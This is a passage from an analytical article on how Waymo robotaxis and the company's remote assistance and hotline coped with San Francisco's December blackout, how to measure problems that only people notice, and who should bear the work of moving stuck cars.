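| 8:24 pm | Mawakana tells Lurie that all the locations are clear |

### Fifty-three minutes on the hotline

Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, the most quoted number from that evening, but the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes each. Even a short hold tied up a dispatcher while 911 was taking about 40% more calls than on an average day.

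At the Chinatown fire, the city had twice messaged autonomous vehicle companies to avoid the area before a dispatcher phoned about the car blocking Grant Avenue. The dispatcher was on hold at 5:45 pm and still on hold at 5:53 pm. By then, the messages, the hotline and presumably the car's own request for help had all failed to clear the street.

At 5:28 pm, city staff asked Waymo to move the car. They had to call back 27 minutes later to ask when the company's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Answering the phone faster would have helped little if no crew could get through the traffic.

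As a third way to reach the company, Lurie texted its co-chief executive, Mawakana. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, said that he got through "pretty immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. His texts avoided the hotline's queue, so in that respect they were a more independent backup. Mawakana first replied with a thumbs-up emoji, and it is unclear whether the texts got any particular car moved sooner. A mayor can't text an executive about every blocked street, and cities without the right phone number can't use this route.

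### Counting cars and counting stoppages

Sources disagree about whether 1,500 to 1,600 is the number of cars that stopped or the number of stoppages. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, also treats the number as a count of cars. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) refers to nearly 1,600 stoppages.

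Wang is right. Waymo at first refused to give the commission any numbers, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported in January. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed in a filing that 829 of its vehicles had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm and had logged 1,593 stoppages. So 1,500 Waymos could not have been stuck there. The average was 1.9 stoppages per car, but some cars may have had none and others several.

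The commission counts a stoppage when a car halts for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that it can't always tell whether the help was necessary, and says some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. That is plausible, although much of the congestion came from the same blackout and some from other Waymos. The count excludes stops shorter than two minutes.

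More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. The rest required vehicle retrieval, in which someone moves the car by hand or tows it. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals, while SFCTA reports at least 63. Both numbers are consistent with the filing. The difference may come from cars that first responders moved. Waymo knew of two such cars, and the city recorded at least four. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way and weren't blocking a road.

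The stoppage count doesn't show how long the streets were blocked. A car that waited three minutes and one that waited an hour each count once, and the detailed durations that Waymo gives the commission are confidential.

### What the two routes had in common

During the blackout, the cars sent more requests for help because traffic signals were dark, and people made more calls because cars had stopped. Some of this would have happened even if Waymo had assigned separate staff to the requests and the calls.

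Waymo also told the city's supervisors that the surge in remote assistance requests had delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA. Waymo hasn't explained how. It counts the Event Response Team, which answers the hotline, among its about 70 remote agents on duty. The team may have been helping with the cars' requests or had too many calls and retrievals of its own.

The surge probably doesn't fully explain the failure. Dispatchers began calling at about 3 pm, roughly two hours before Waymo says its request volume became unusual. The hotline had also failed earlier, on 8 June 2025, when there was no citywide blackout. Dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

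A shared communications network would be a more serious weakness than shared staff, because adding agents wouldn't help if messages didn't reach them. Before Waymo had explained the backlog, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that lost communications might have caused it. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account fits the last explanation best but doesn't rule out the other two.

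Smith also noticed that some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to go while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer.

### An illustrative queue

The following numbers are invented, apart from the 70 agents, and are not an estimate of what happened in San Francisco. Suppose that all 70 agents answer cars' requests and take 30 seconds over each. Together they clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute for 30 minutes, the queue grows by 60 a minute:

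(200 − 140) × 30 = 1,800 requests waiting

The last car to join the queue waits about 13 minutes while the agents clear those 1,800 requests at 140 a minute. If arrivals fall to 100 a minute after the surge, the backlog shrinks by only 40 requests a minute and takes another 45 minutes to clear.

If each car had only one request open at a time, Waymo's 829 cars could not have produced a queue this long, but a fleet several times larger could.

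Now suppose a dispatcher phones at the end of the 30 minutes. The table shows how long the caller and the last car wait under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Requests waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the last car | Wait for the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins one queue | 1,800 | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Four agents answer only the hotline | 2,040 | 15 minutes | None, if one of the four is free |
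| One pool of agents, who take hotline calls first | About 1,800 | 13 minutes | About a second |
| One queue, with 30% fewer requests from the cars | None | None | None |

Separating the hotline adds about two and a half minutes to the cars' wait and cuts the dispatcher's by 13 minutes. Four people could probably have handled San Francisco's calls. If each call took five minutes, they could handle 48 an hour, and the city's dispatchers made 31 in five hours. Calls from police officers, firefighters and other cities would add to that number, and calls tend to come in bunches.

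However, these four people have little to do on a quiet day. Keeping four posts filled around the clock takes 672 hours a week, or about 17 full-time employees before holidays and sickness. If the six incidents in San Francisco on the previous Saturday had each led to a five-minute call, the staff would have spent half an hour on them out of 96 staff-hours. Waymo could give hotline staff other work that they can drop at once, such as reviewing old cases, but not work that would leave a car waiting if interrupted.

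Giving hotline calls priority in a shared pool looks much cheaper, but it works only if every agent is qualified to deal with emergency crews. With 70 such agents on 30-second jobs, one would become free about twice a second. Waymo reserves this work for a specialised team whose tasks take much longer than 30 seconds. If there are only a few specialists and all of them are arranging tow trucks, a dispatcher could be on hold for a long time even with priority.

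Hotline staff also need to be able to open the stuck car's request themselves and answer it out of turn. Otherwise the dispatcher gets a quick answer but the car's request stays at the back of the queue.

### What Waymo promised

Waymo's main change should reduce the number of requests its cars make. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context at dark traffic signals. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told the supervisors in March 2026 that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to Wang. A 30% cut in requests would be enough to prevent the backlog in the illustrative queue, though in practice requests would still bunch up.

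William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had argued that letting the cars go without this extra check could have resolved the jams. But without the check, nobody at Waymo can catch a mistake before the car enters the junction. The cars' record on 20 December is somewhat reassuring, but Waymo has not published how often agents responded to a car's request to go by telling it to wait.

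According to SFCTA, Waymo also promised a "triage-type of system" for operational problems and more training for the staff who answer the hotline. Triage would put a car blocking a fire engine ahead of one waiting on an empty side street, whichever request came first, but the agents need to know which is which. The car may not have detected the fire engine behind it, so a dispatcher's call could be the best evidence of which car to help first.

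Bringing in extra agents when demand rises would also shorten the queue. In the example, keeping up with 200 requests a minute would take 30 more agents. If they started 15 minutes into the surge, the backlog would stop growing at 900 and the last car would wait four and a half minutes instead of 13. Waymo's new alarm for a rise in requests should help it call people in. On 20 December, the company could have called them in even earlier, because the surge came nearly four hours after the outage began.

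Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the supervisors that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not give numbers. Waymo also declined to say when its capacity would increase. Jain said the company already adjusted the supply of agents to demand, which seems inconsistent with what happened in December. Another idea at the hearing was to pay companies such as DoorDash, whose couriers are already on the streets, to help stalled cars. That might shorten the wait for a field team if the couriers could get through the traffic.

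Cooper admitted that "we did not perform well" on the hotline and said a line would now always be open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. He would not commit to sending the city's messages about areas to avoid directly to Waymo's software. Since July, California law has required companies to act on such messages and to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

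Waymo also said it had kept running for so long because it wanted riders to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Those are fair reasons not to stop at 1:09 pm, but weaker ones at 5 pm, when the queue was growing and the hotline was already having problems.

The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May for more detail on how it protects riders during major disruptions. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion in August after the company described its incident teams, its ways of limiting disruption and its messages to riders. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in a protest against the expansion, but commission staff ruled that road safety was a matter for the DMV. San Francisco had asked that companies go beyond a written plan and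 rehearse emergencies with city agencies, in tabletop exercises and, if necessary, on the road.

### Later tests

No power cut on the same scale seems to have tested these changes since, but two other events in San Francisco strained some of them.

After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and needed towing. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, also reported that cars without charge blocked traffic. Neither new software for dark signals nor a faster answer from a remote agent could move a car with a flat battery. To retrieve the cars, crews and tow trucks had to get through the same traffic.

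Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November. It had tracked the storm and cut the number of cars on the road in advance, and it paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several robotaxis caused traffic jams. This looks like an improvement on December, when Waymo took almost five hours to suspend rides, but Waymo had warning of the storm and none of the substation fire. None of these accounts reports how long callers to the hotline waited.

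Two days after the flood, Waymo recalled its robotaxis to update their software. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one problem was how they handle junctions where a person is directing traffic. Police directed traffic at some San Francisco junctions during the blackout, so a car that crosses more decisively when the traffic lights are out must also notice when an officer is telling it to stop.

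In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman said that after a failure like this one, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a much harder test because within minutes it could cut power and phone service, start fires and block the roads that retrieval crews use. Extra agents and a separate hotline would then help only where messages still got through. Elsewhere, the cars would have to get out of the way on their own, or people on the street would have to move them without first asking Waymo to unlock the controls.

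## How much of the help depends on people noticing

Even on an ordinary day, people report some vehicles that the software has not flagged, but nobody outside the companies knows how many. A company with a complete record of its calls would also struggle to give a number, because some faults never lead to a call.

### The share to measure

Take one city and one month, and count every event in which a driverless vehicle needed help. That means the vehicle was stuck, in the way or doing something wrong, and someone at the company could have improved matters if they had known in time. Each event falls into one of three groups:

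- The car flagged it. The ADS requested help or fleet monitoring raised an alert, whether or not a person also called.
- Only people flagged it. A rider, first responder or bystander contacted the company, and its own systems raised nothing.
- Neither flagged it.

Dividing each group by the total gives three shares that add up to 100%. The human-only share covers events that only people flagged, which the company would not have known about if no one had reported them.

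The total depends on who decides that a vehicle needed help. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) mentions residents who complained about driverless cars idling on their streets all night. The company may see only a car waiting for its next passenger, and nothing triggers a help request from the ADS. These nights raise the human-only share if they count as events, and are otherwise left out of the calculation.

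Timing can also put an event in the wrong group. Suppose a car blocks a lane and would ask for help after ten minutes, but a neighbour phones after one. If the call gets the car moving in the third minute, the car never sends its request, and the event looks human-only. The call saved at least seven minutes, but the company would have found out anyway.

### Why a share of calls is misleading

Counting contacts would be much easier than counting events. In an invented example, a company's cars send 12,000 requests in a month, and staff later judge that these included 900 separate events that needed help. People make 240 calls about 120 events, 90 of which the car had also flagged.

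| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People's share of all contacts | 240 of 12,240 | 2% |
| Share of known events that people reported | 120 of 930 | 13% |
| Share of known events that only people reported | 30 of 930 | 3% |

People look almost irrelevant at 2%, mainly because the cars send so many requests that need no answer. The company already knew about many of the events credited to people in the 13%. The 3% is closest to the share of events that only people flagged, but it leaves out every event that neither the car nor a person flagged.

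The share of calls made by people can also overstate how much help depends on people noticing. If 15 drivers phone about the same blocked junction, they add 15 calls but only one event.

### What the seven companies withheld

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote assistance sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what proportion change the vehicle's driving plan. His office reported that all seven refused to disclose the frequency.

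These companies refused to say how often their vehicles get help. Interiano wrote for Aurora that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that its rate keeps changing and that companies measure theirs too differently to compare. Nuro cited concerns about security and confidentiality, and Zoox gave no number. Tesla's letter skips question 1(c), which asked about frequency.

Waymo acknowledged that it keeps "detailed internal metrics" on requests, broken down by city and time of day, but withheld them as trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the ADS performs, since the ADS answers most of them itself. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed the driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would have largely addressed the objection.

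Motional came closest to giving a number. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped vehicles past unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. These are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show whether Motional's vehicles now need less help. If there were 1,000 interactions in 2022, about 900 involved obstacles. A 6% share now could mean 60 of 1,000 interactions or 600 of 10,000.

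Even full answers to Markey's questions would have left out most of the problems people notice. He asked about remote assistance, which at Waymo does not include riders' calls. A single total from Tesla would have mixed riders' requests with requests from the cars.

### What cities and regulators have counted

The public records were made for other purposes, and each covers only part of the problem.

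| Record | Who noticed | Main gaps | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's incident reports | Residents and city staff | Events that nobody reported to the city | History, up to August 2023 |
| Cruise's vehicle retrievals | Not stated | Events that staff resolved remotely | History, January to July 2023 |
| Austin's dashboard | Residents and city departments | Reports made only to a company or on social media | Current, since 2023 |
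| California's stoppage reports | Probably the companies, from vehicle data | Faults in moving cars, and most of Waymo's public data | Current, since 2025 |

San Francisco's total comes from an August 2023 hearing at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) reported almost 600 incidents since driverless operations began and called this "likely a fraction" of the real number. The city could not check this because the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly.

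City staff had good reason not to report everything they saw. The same officials pointed out that someone directing traffic can't safely leave a junction to talk to a remote adviser about one car. An officer in that position may wave at the car, give up and deal with the next problem. Neither the company nor the city's list will then have a record of the fault, even though the officer noticed it.

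The public copy of Cruise's answers to NHTSA omits the company's retrieval counts and response times. Elsewhere, Cruise reported 177 retrievals between 1 January and 18 July 2023, including 26 with a passenger in the car. Waymo counted 58 retrievals in the first half of that year and said its crews took ten minutes on average.

These totals don't show who reported the problem, but Cruise's breakdown shows how often a rider could have. In 151 of its 177 retrievals, or 85%, there was no rider to press a support button. If the car had failed to ask for help in one of those cases, Cruise would have had to rely on fleet monitoring or on someone outside the car. Cruise no longer runs robotaxis, and the share of retrievals without a rider may be quite different today.

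Austin still updates its dashboard every week. Staff compile it from 311 requests and reports by other city departments, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*. The city tells witnesses they can also contact the company directly, but reports made that way may never appear on the dashboard.

Reports also depend on where officials are. According to Axios, Austin's police reported three Waymo incidents on one day in October 2024, during a weekend with a Formula 1 race and a major football game. The city had 19 reports about Waymo at the time. The cars may have coped worse with the crowds, but there were also far more officers on the street to see them.

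School bus violations offer a rough check on how complete the dashboard is. Dallas Observer (2026) found 31 incidents on it for the year so far, including two in which cars failed to stop for a school bus. According to the Austin Chronicle, Austin's school district had issued Waymo at least 25 citations for passing stopped buses since August 2025. The district had already counted 19 cases by November, so only about six can be compared with the dashboard's two, and some of those may have happened in December. The dashboard probably missed some violations that the district knew about. Few of these would count as events needing help, since a car passes a bus in seconds and nobody could call in time.

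California's reports should be the best source. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that companies previously did not have to report stoppages in detail. They now do, but the public can see little of what Waymo files. Platform Aeronaut, a website that indexes the filings, lists only one row in Waymo's public stoppage file for each quarter from early 2025 to early 2026. One of those quarters includes the blackout, so the single row is presumably a placeholder for data that Waymo considers confidential.

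Zoox has published more data. For April to June 2026, Platform Aeronaut counts 935 rows in Zoox's stoppage file for driverless cars and 671 in its file for cars with a safety driver. The index does not show what each row records, so the number of rows may not equal the number of separate stoppages.

Row counts can be a very misleading measure of how many people complained. Waymo's public files on incidents and complaints for the first quarter of 2026 have about 4.9 million rows, more than its trip files for the same period. It is very unlikely that so many people complained. Much of the total probably comes from pickups and drop-offs more than 18 inches from the kerb, which the CPUC also counts as incidents.

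None of these records gives the share of problems that only people noticed. That share is very unlikely to be zero, because people have reported cars that idled all night or drove past police, and the automated driving system probably would not have flagged either.

### Estimating the events that nobody reported

Two incomplete lists can sometimes be used to estimate how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

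For driverless cars, one list has the events that the car flagged and the other has the events that people reported. Call the number on the car's list *n*₁, the number on the people's list *n*₂, and the number on both *m*. The estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In the invented month above, the car flagged 900 events, people reported 120, and 90 were on both lists. So the car had flagged 90 of the 120 events that people reported, or 75%. If it is equally good at flagging the events that people did not report, then its 900 events are 75% of the total:

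*N* = 900 × 120 / 90 = 1,200

| | People reported it | People did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car flagged it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Car did not flag it | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 120 | 1,080 | 1,200 |

The company knows about 930 events and can estimate that it missed another 270. The car flagged 75% of all the events, people alone flagged 2.5%, and neither flagged 22.5%. The 2.5% doesn't show that the software hardly needs the public, because nine times as many events went unflagged by either.

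The ratio is nine to one because people reported only a tenth of the events. Suppose the same cars had the same faults in a city where people reported 60% of them. People would report 720 events, of which the cars would have flagged 540. The human-only share would rise from 2.5% to 15%, and the share that neither the cars nor people flagged would fall from 22.5% to 10%, even though the software would be no worse. A low human-only share can therefore mean either that the cars flag nearly everything or that people seldom report what the cars miss.

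With these numbers, a standard 95% range for the total is about 1,080 to 1,310, so the number of events that nobody flagged could be about 150 to 380. That range accounts only for chance in which events end up on which list. It is valid only if the method suits the data, which is doubtful here.

### When the estimate is too low

The formula works only if events on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the second. This isn't true of blocked roads, because a car standing in a junction is obvious to the drivers behind it, and the ADS usually detects the problem too. The drivers and the ADS may both miss a car that drives smoothly in the wrong place.

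Suppose there are 1,000 blocked roads and 1,000 quiet faults. The car flags 90% of the blocked roads, and people report 20% of them. The car flags 10% of the quiet faults, and people report 2%.

| | Blocked roads | Quiet faults | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of events | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Car flagged | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| People reported | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| On both lists | 180 | 2 | 182 |
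| Estimated total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,209 |

The combined lists give an estimated total of 1,209 events, but the true total is 2,000. The company would think that about 170 events were missing from both lists, when 962 were, nearly all of them quiet faults.

Estimating each type separately fixes the problem in this example only because the numbers are neat. The estimate for quiet faults depends on just two matches. It would be 2,000 with one match and 667 with three. A real company would probably have the least data on the faults it most needs to know about.

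Waymo's recent trouble with closed freeway lanes may be a fault of this kind. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight cases between 1 October and 6 November in which its cars drove into closed lanes, and three more a few days after a software update meant to reduce them. California has since barred Waymo from its freeways. A car that does not recognise a closure probably would not request help with it, and a driver passing at 60 miles an hour is unlikely to look up Waymo's phone number. Wilkins does not say who noticed the cases first. Waymo could have searched its data for others after learning of one, so the total may include cases that nobody reported at the time.

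Capture–recapture can't estimate the number of faults that have no chance of being on either list. For example, if an empty car circles an empty car park at night and its software classifies this as normal driving, nobody will report it.

### When the estimate is too high

Quick help has the opposite effect. If a remote agent gets a car moving within 20 seconds, the people behind it have no reason to call. Suppose this had happened in half of the 90 events on both lists in the original example. People would then have reported 75 events instead of 120, with 45 on both lists, and the estimate would rise from 1,200 to 1,500. The company would appear to be missing more events only because its staff responded quickly. Leaving out events that last less than two minutes would reduce this error, though it would also remove some dangerous ones.

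False reports also inflate the estimate. A car that has stopped for a pedestrian can look stuck to someone two cars behind. If 20 of the 30 events that only people reported were mistakes of this kind, removing them would cut the people's list to 100, the estimated total to 1,000, and the number that nobody flagged from 270 to 90. Austin does not validate its reports, so anyone using the dashboard as the people's list would have to check them first.

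Matching is difficult too. A caller might say that a white Waymo was blocking Grant Avenue "around six", without giving a number plate. If several Waymos stopped there that evening, staff could easily pick the wrong one or find no match. Missing ten true matches in the original example would raise the estimate to 1,350, and counting ten false ones would lower it to 1,080.

Two lists exist for the San Francisco blackout, the city's 42 incidents and Waymo's 1,593 stoppages, but nobody has published which entries match. San Francisco told the CPUC that its own records could not give a comprehensive view, and pointed to Waymo's stoppage data to help fill the gaps. If all 42 incidents matched a stoppage, the formula would give a total of 1,593, which would suggest that Waymo had missed nothing. If only half matched, the estimated total would be about 3,200. These calculations would need care because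 one of the city's incidents could involve several cars.

An estimate would also go out of date. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo expanding to 15 American cities and meeting situations that its cars can't yet handle. A detection rate from San Francisco in the spring may be wrong for Dallas in the autumn.

### What companies would need to record

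Waymo records every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, and May Mobility keeps a database of remote assistance sessions that its managers search regularly. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance software. But these logs begin only once somebody is helping the vehicle. To estimate the human-only share, a company would need one record per event, with at least the following fields.

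| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| An event number shared by all related requests and calls | Avoids counting an event twice and shows which events are on both lists |
| Vehicle, location and start time, from the vehicle's data | Lets staff match vague reports to the right car |
| Time and source of every flag (ADS, fleet monitoring, rider, first responder, bystander or employee) | Shows who noticed first, and whether anyone else did |
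| Calls that nobody answered or that the caller abandoned | Keeps people's failed attempts on their list |
| Type of fault, and whether the car was moving | Allows separate estimates for blocked roads and quiet faults |
| A reviewer's decision on whether the car needed help | Removes false reports and requests that the ADS resolved alone |
| When and how the event ended | Shows whether quick help prevented a second flag |
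| Reference number of any 311 or 911 report | Links the company's list to the city's |

If the record of an event starts when the first person calls, every event will seem to have got attention immediately. Data from the vehicle should show when the vehicle actually stopped or went the wrong way.

Even good logs would miss the events that neither list could contain. A company could look for those by having people review recordings of randomly chosen hours of driving, without knowing what had been flagged. Suppose the fleet in the original example drove 100,000 hours that month. The 270 unflagged events would then average about 2.7 per 1,000 hours, so reviewers would need to cover about 11,000 hours to find 30 of them. At four times normal speed, that is roughly a year and a half of work for one person. Reviewers would overlook some faults, especially at that speed, but a company with thousands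 of cars could afford to pay for the work.

California could start to measure this roughly with data it already collects. The CPUC requires the date, time, location and vehicle number for each incident, and whether there was a complaint about, for example, a blocked lane. Its staff could compare those complaints with the companies' confidential stoppage reports. The minimum required fields don't include when a complaint arrived or who noticed the problem first, so the comparison would not separate live requests from complaints made the next day. Adding those two fields would be a small change.

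Companies could also publish the proportion of events reported by people that the car had already flagged, which in the invented month is 90 of 120, or 75%. This would not reveal to competitors how many help requests their cars make per mile. The number would probably overstate how well the cars detect problems, because people mostly report conspicuous events that software also finds easy to detect. If it were still low, the company would have a serious problem with faults that its cars do not detect.

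## Who should do the noticing and the moving

Whether it is fair to rely on people for problems that only they notice depends partly on how much work they end up doing. A passer-by may notice a stuck car in seconds, but a police officer can spend half an hour moving it. Even a full count of these problems would not settle the question, because it would leave out that work.

### When the company calls 911

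On 30 August 2025, a burning car started a grass fire beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, and the flames jumped the freeway. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that the highway patrol closed the road in both directions and escorted some stranded drivers the wrong way back to an exit. One stranded car, a Waymo with a passenger in the back, at first tried to keep driving south.

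A member of Waymo's remote staff phoned 911 to have officers drive a car away and arrange transport for its passenger. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* (March 2026) quotes a recording in which the caller says "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around." A highway patrol officer took over the car. That took about 30 minutes, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

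This was the reverse of a human-raised request, because Waymo knew about the problem and asked a public service to solve it. It does the same when its staff call 911 about a rider who won't wake. Waymo has its own roadside team, but the closure might have kept that team out, and the officer was already there, although he had come to deal with a fire.

TechCrunch identified at least six cases in which first responders took control of Waymos and moved them out of traffic during emergencies. That is not many for a fleet of thousands, but each time the crews had other work to do.

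### The roadside assistance dispute

At San Francisco's March 2026 hearing on the blackout, Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, said police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for driverless cars, and that this was not "tenable". Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, told the supervisors that crews can ask Waymo to move a car remotely. According to KQED, he added that crews can't always get through, and that the remote staff sometimes can't move the car.

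Waymo's Sam Cooper answered that the company had helped train 1,000 of the city's first responders online, Landymore reports in *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that Waymo still seemed to expect responders to do the job and was only offering to train them to do it better.

Mahmood had a point, but training should help. Two days before the blackout, the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA, 2025) announced an online course with Waymo for emergency crews and tow-truck operators, and officers who take it should need less time to move a car. Crews may still have to learn several systems, because companies use different vehicles and procedures, according to police officials who spoke to the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF).

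Waymo's spokesperson said that first responders had asked for the ability to move the cars, and that the company did "not seek to make it the default". According to SFCTA, Waymo also accepted at the hearing that there was too much reliance on responders to remove its disabled cars. So neither side fully defends the current arrangement, but they disagree about how much of it is tolerable and who should pay for the alternative.

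### The operators' case

Companies and their supporters tend to make this argument in pieces. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Every driver relies on other people to point out trouble.
2. Calls from people are an extra layer on top of a system that already asks for help.
3. Driverless cars crash less than human drivers do.
4. Some calls, and some cars for other people to move, are a fair price for fewer injuries.

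Human drivers also rely on strangers. Other motorists flash their headlights at someone who has forgotten to turn theirs on, and a driver who passes out needs somebody to stop and help. But a stranger can tap on a human driver's window, whereas the woman who tried to save KitKat had no quick way to reach anyone at Waymo. Motorists also pay for much of their own rescue. Supervisor Alan Wong told the hearing that first responders "should not be AAA roadside assistance", a service that the motoring club's members pay for.

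Calls from the public are an extra layer only if the company would monitor its cars just as carefully without them. If it spends less on monitoring because it expects the public to call, the callers become an unpaid part of the main system. Outsiders can't tell which is happening because the companies don't publish how they decide on staffing. Two days after the blackout, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quoted a San Francisco official as saying that Waymo had responded well "after we informed them of the problems" but should be "more proactive". The praise was generous, given how long dispatchers had spent on hold, and the official's account also implies that Waymo was waiting for others to report the problems.

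The safety numbers are the operators' best evidence. Waymo says that in San Francisco its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* also cites Waymo's claim of 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Crash statistics leave out delays, such as when a car holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything. Still, delays would have to harm a great many people to offset reductions that large.

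The claim that the burden on the public is a fair exchange for safer roads is much weaker. Pedestrians who never ride in a Waymo gain from fewer crashes, so it is reasonable to ask the public to put up with something in return. But the safety comes from how the cars drive, and the company could keep all of it while paying its own staff to collect stuck cars. The exchange would be fair only if a proper road crew cost so much that the company had to run far fewer cars, which seems unlikely when it plans to expand from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000.

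### The cities' case

The cities' argument also has four premises:

1. A human driver would notice that the car was in the way and move it.
2. Without a driver, that work falls on emergency crews, dispatchers and bystanders.
3. Those people did not choose the work, and the company does not pay them for it.
4. The work takes crews away from emergencies.

Human drivers sometimes double-park, freeze when they hear a siren or leave broken-down cars in traffic. Those at the Redwood City fire needed an escort too, but unlike the Waymo, they could drive themselves out once officers had shown them the way. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department told ABC7 San Francisco about fire engines that ended up nose to nose with a Waymo that had detected the sirens and stopped but hadn't cleared the road. Most human drivers would at least have tried to back up.

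Waymo's best reply to the claim that others do the work is that its own people do most of it. On the night of the blackout, its roadside staff and tow trucks made 62 retrievals, while first responders moved at least two cars. But those numbers leave out a lot of work. Carroll testified that police had to help clear Waymos from at least four intersections, in some cases by calling the company or a tow truck. A count of retrievals doesn't include the time officers and dispatchers spent on those calls.

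Police and firefighters earn a salary, and clearing roads is an ordinary part of their job. Cities don't usually bill a motorist when an officer pushes their car to the kerb. But a company with thousands of cars can plan for breakdowns in a way that a single motorist can't. Cities also had little say in whether to take on the work. California and Texas regulate driverless cars at state level, so local departments can generally only ask a company to change how it operates, as WIRED explained in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. Bystanders have the strongest complaint about choice and pay, since nobody pays them.

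The amount of emergency time lost is hard to judge. Waymo told Axios that the episode on Nueces Street in Austin lasted less than three minutes. Elias said that his department had 31 internal reports about driverless cars, which is a modest number for records that go back years, though an officer has to write each one. An average would be misleading because ten minutes of an officer's time matters far more during a shooting than on a quiet afternoon, and several of the known cases happened at especially bad times. Carroll also pointed out that extra 911 calls can delay the response to someone else's emergency.

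The operators have the stronger argument about noticing, because people on the street will see some faults first, however good the software is, and a short call is little trouble for them if somebody answers it. Moving cars takes longer, can take crews away from an emergency, and is work that a company can hire people to do, so the cities have the stronger argument there.

### What each remedy would shift

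| Remedy | What it shifts to the company | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company road crews with response times | Moving the car | Staff on standby around the clock | Crews can get stuck in the same traffic |
| Fee for responders' time | The bill, but not the work | Paperwork for the city | Probably too small to change behaviour |
| Fines for long blockages | A penalty for being slow | Legal action by the city | Short blockages go unpunished |
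| Continuous fleet monitoring | Noticing | Many more remote staff | Staff may see a stuck car and still be unable to move it |
| Public disclosure | The burden of showing how well it copes | Record-keeping | Changes nothing by itself |

California has chosen a mix of road crews, fines and disclosure. Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will require driverless-car companies to send someone when a car is blocking the road, starting in July 2028. They have had no such duty until now, according to Conklin (2026) in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for the state's league of cities.

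### Road crews

Under the new law, a company must immediately send a "local incident technician" when it learns of a crash or other incident, or when an emergency official or 911 centre asks for one. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the DMV has until 1 July 2028 to publish guidelines on how soon a technician should arrive.

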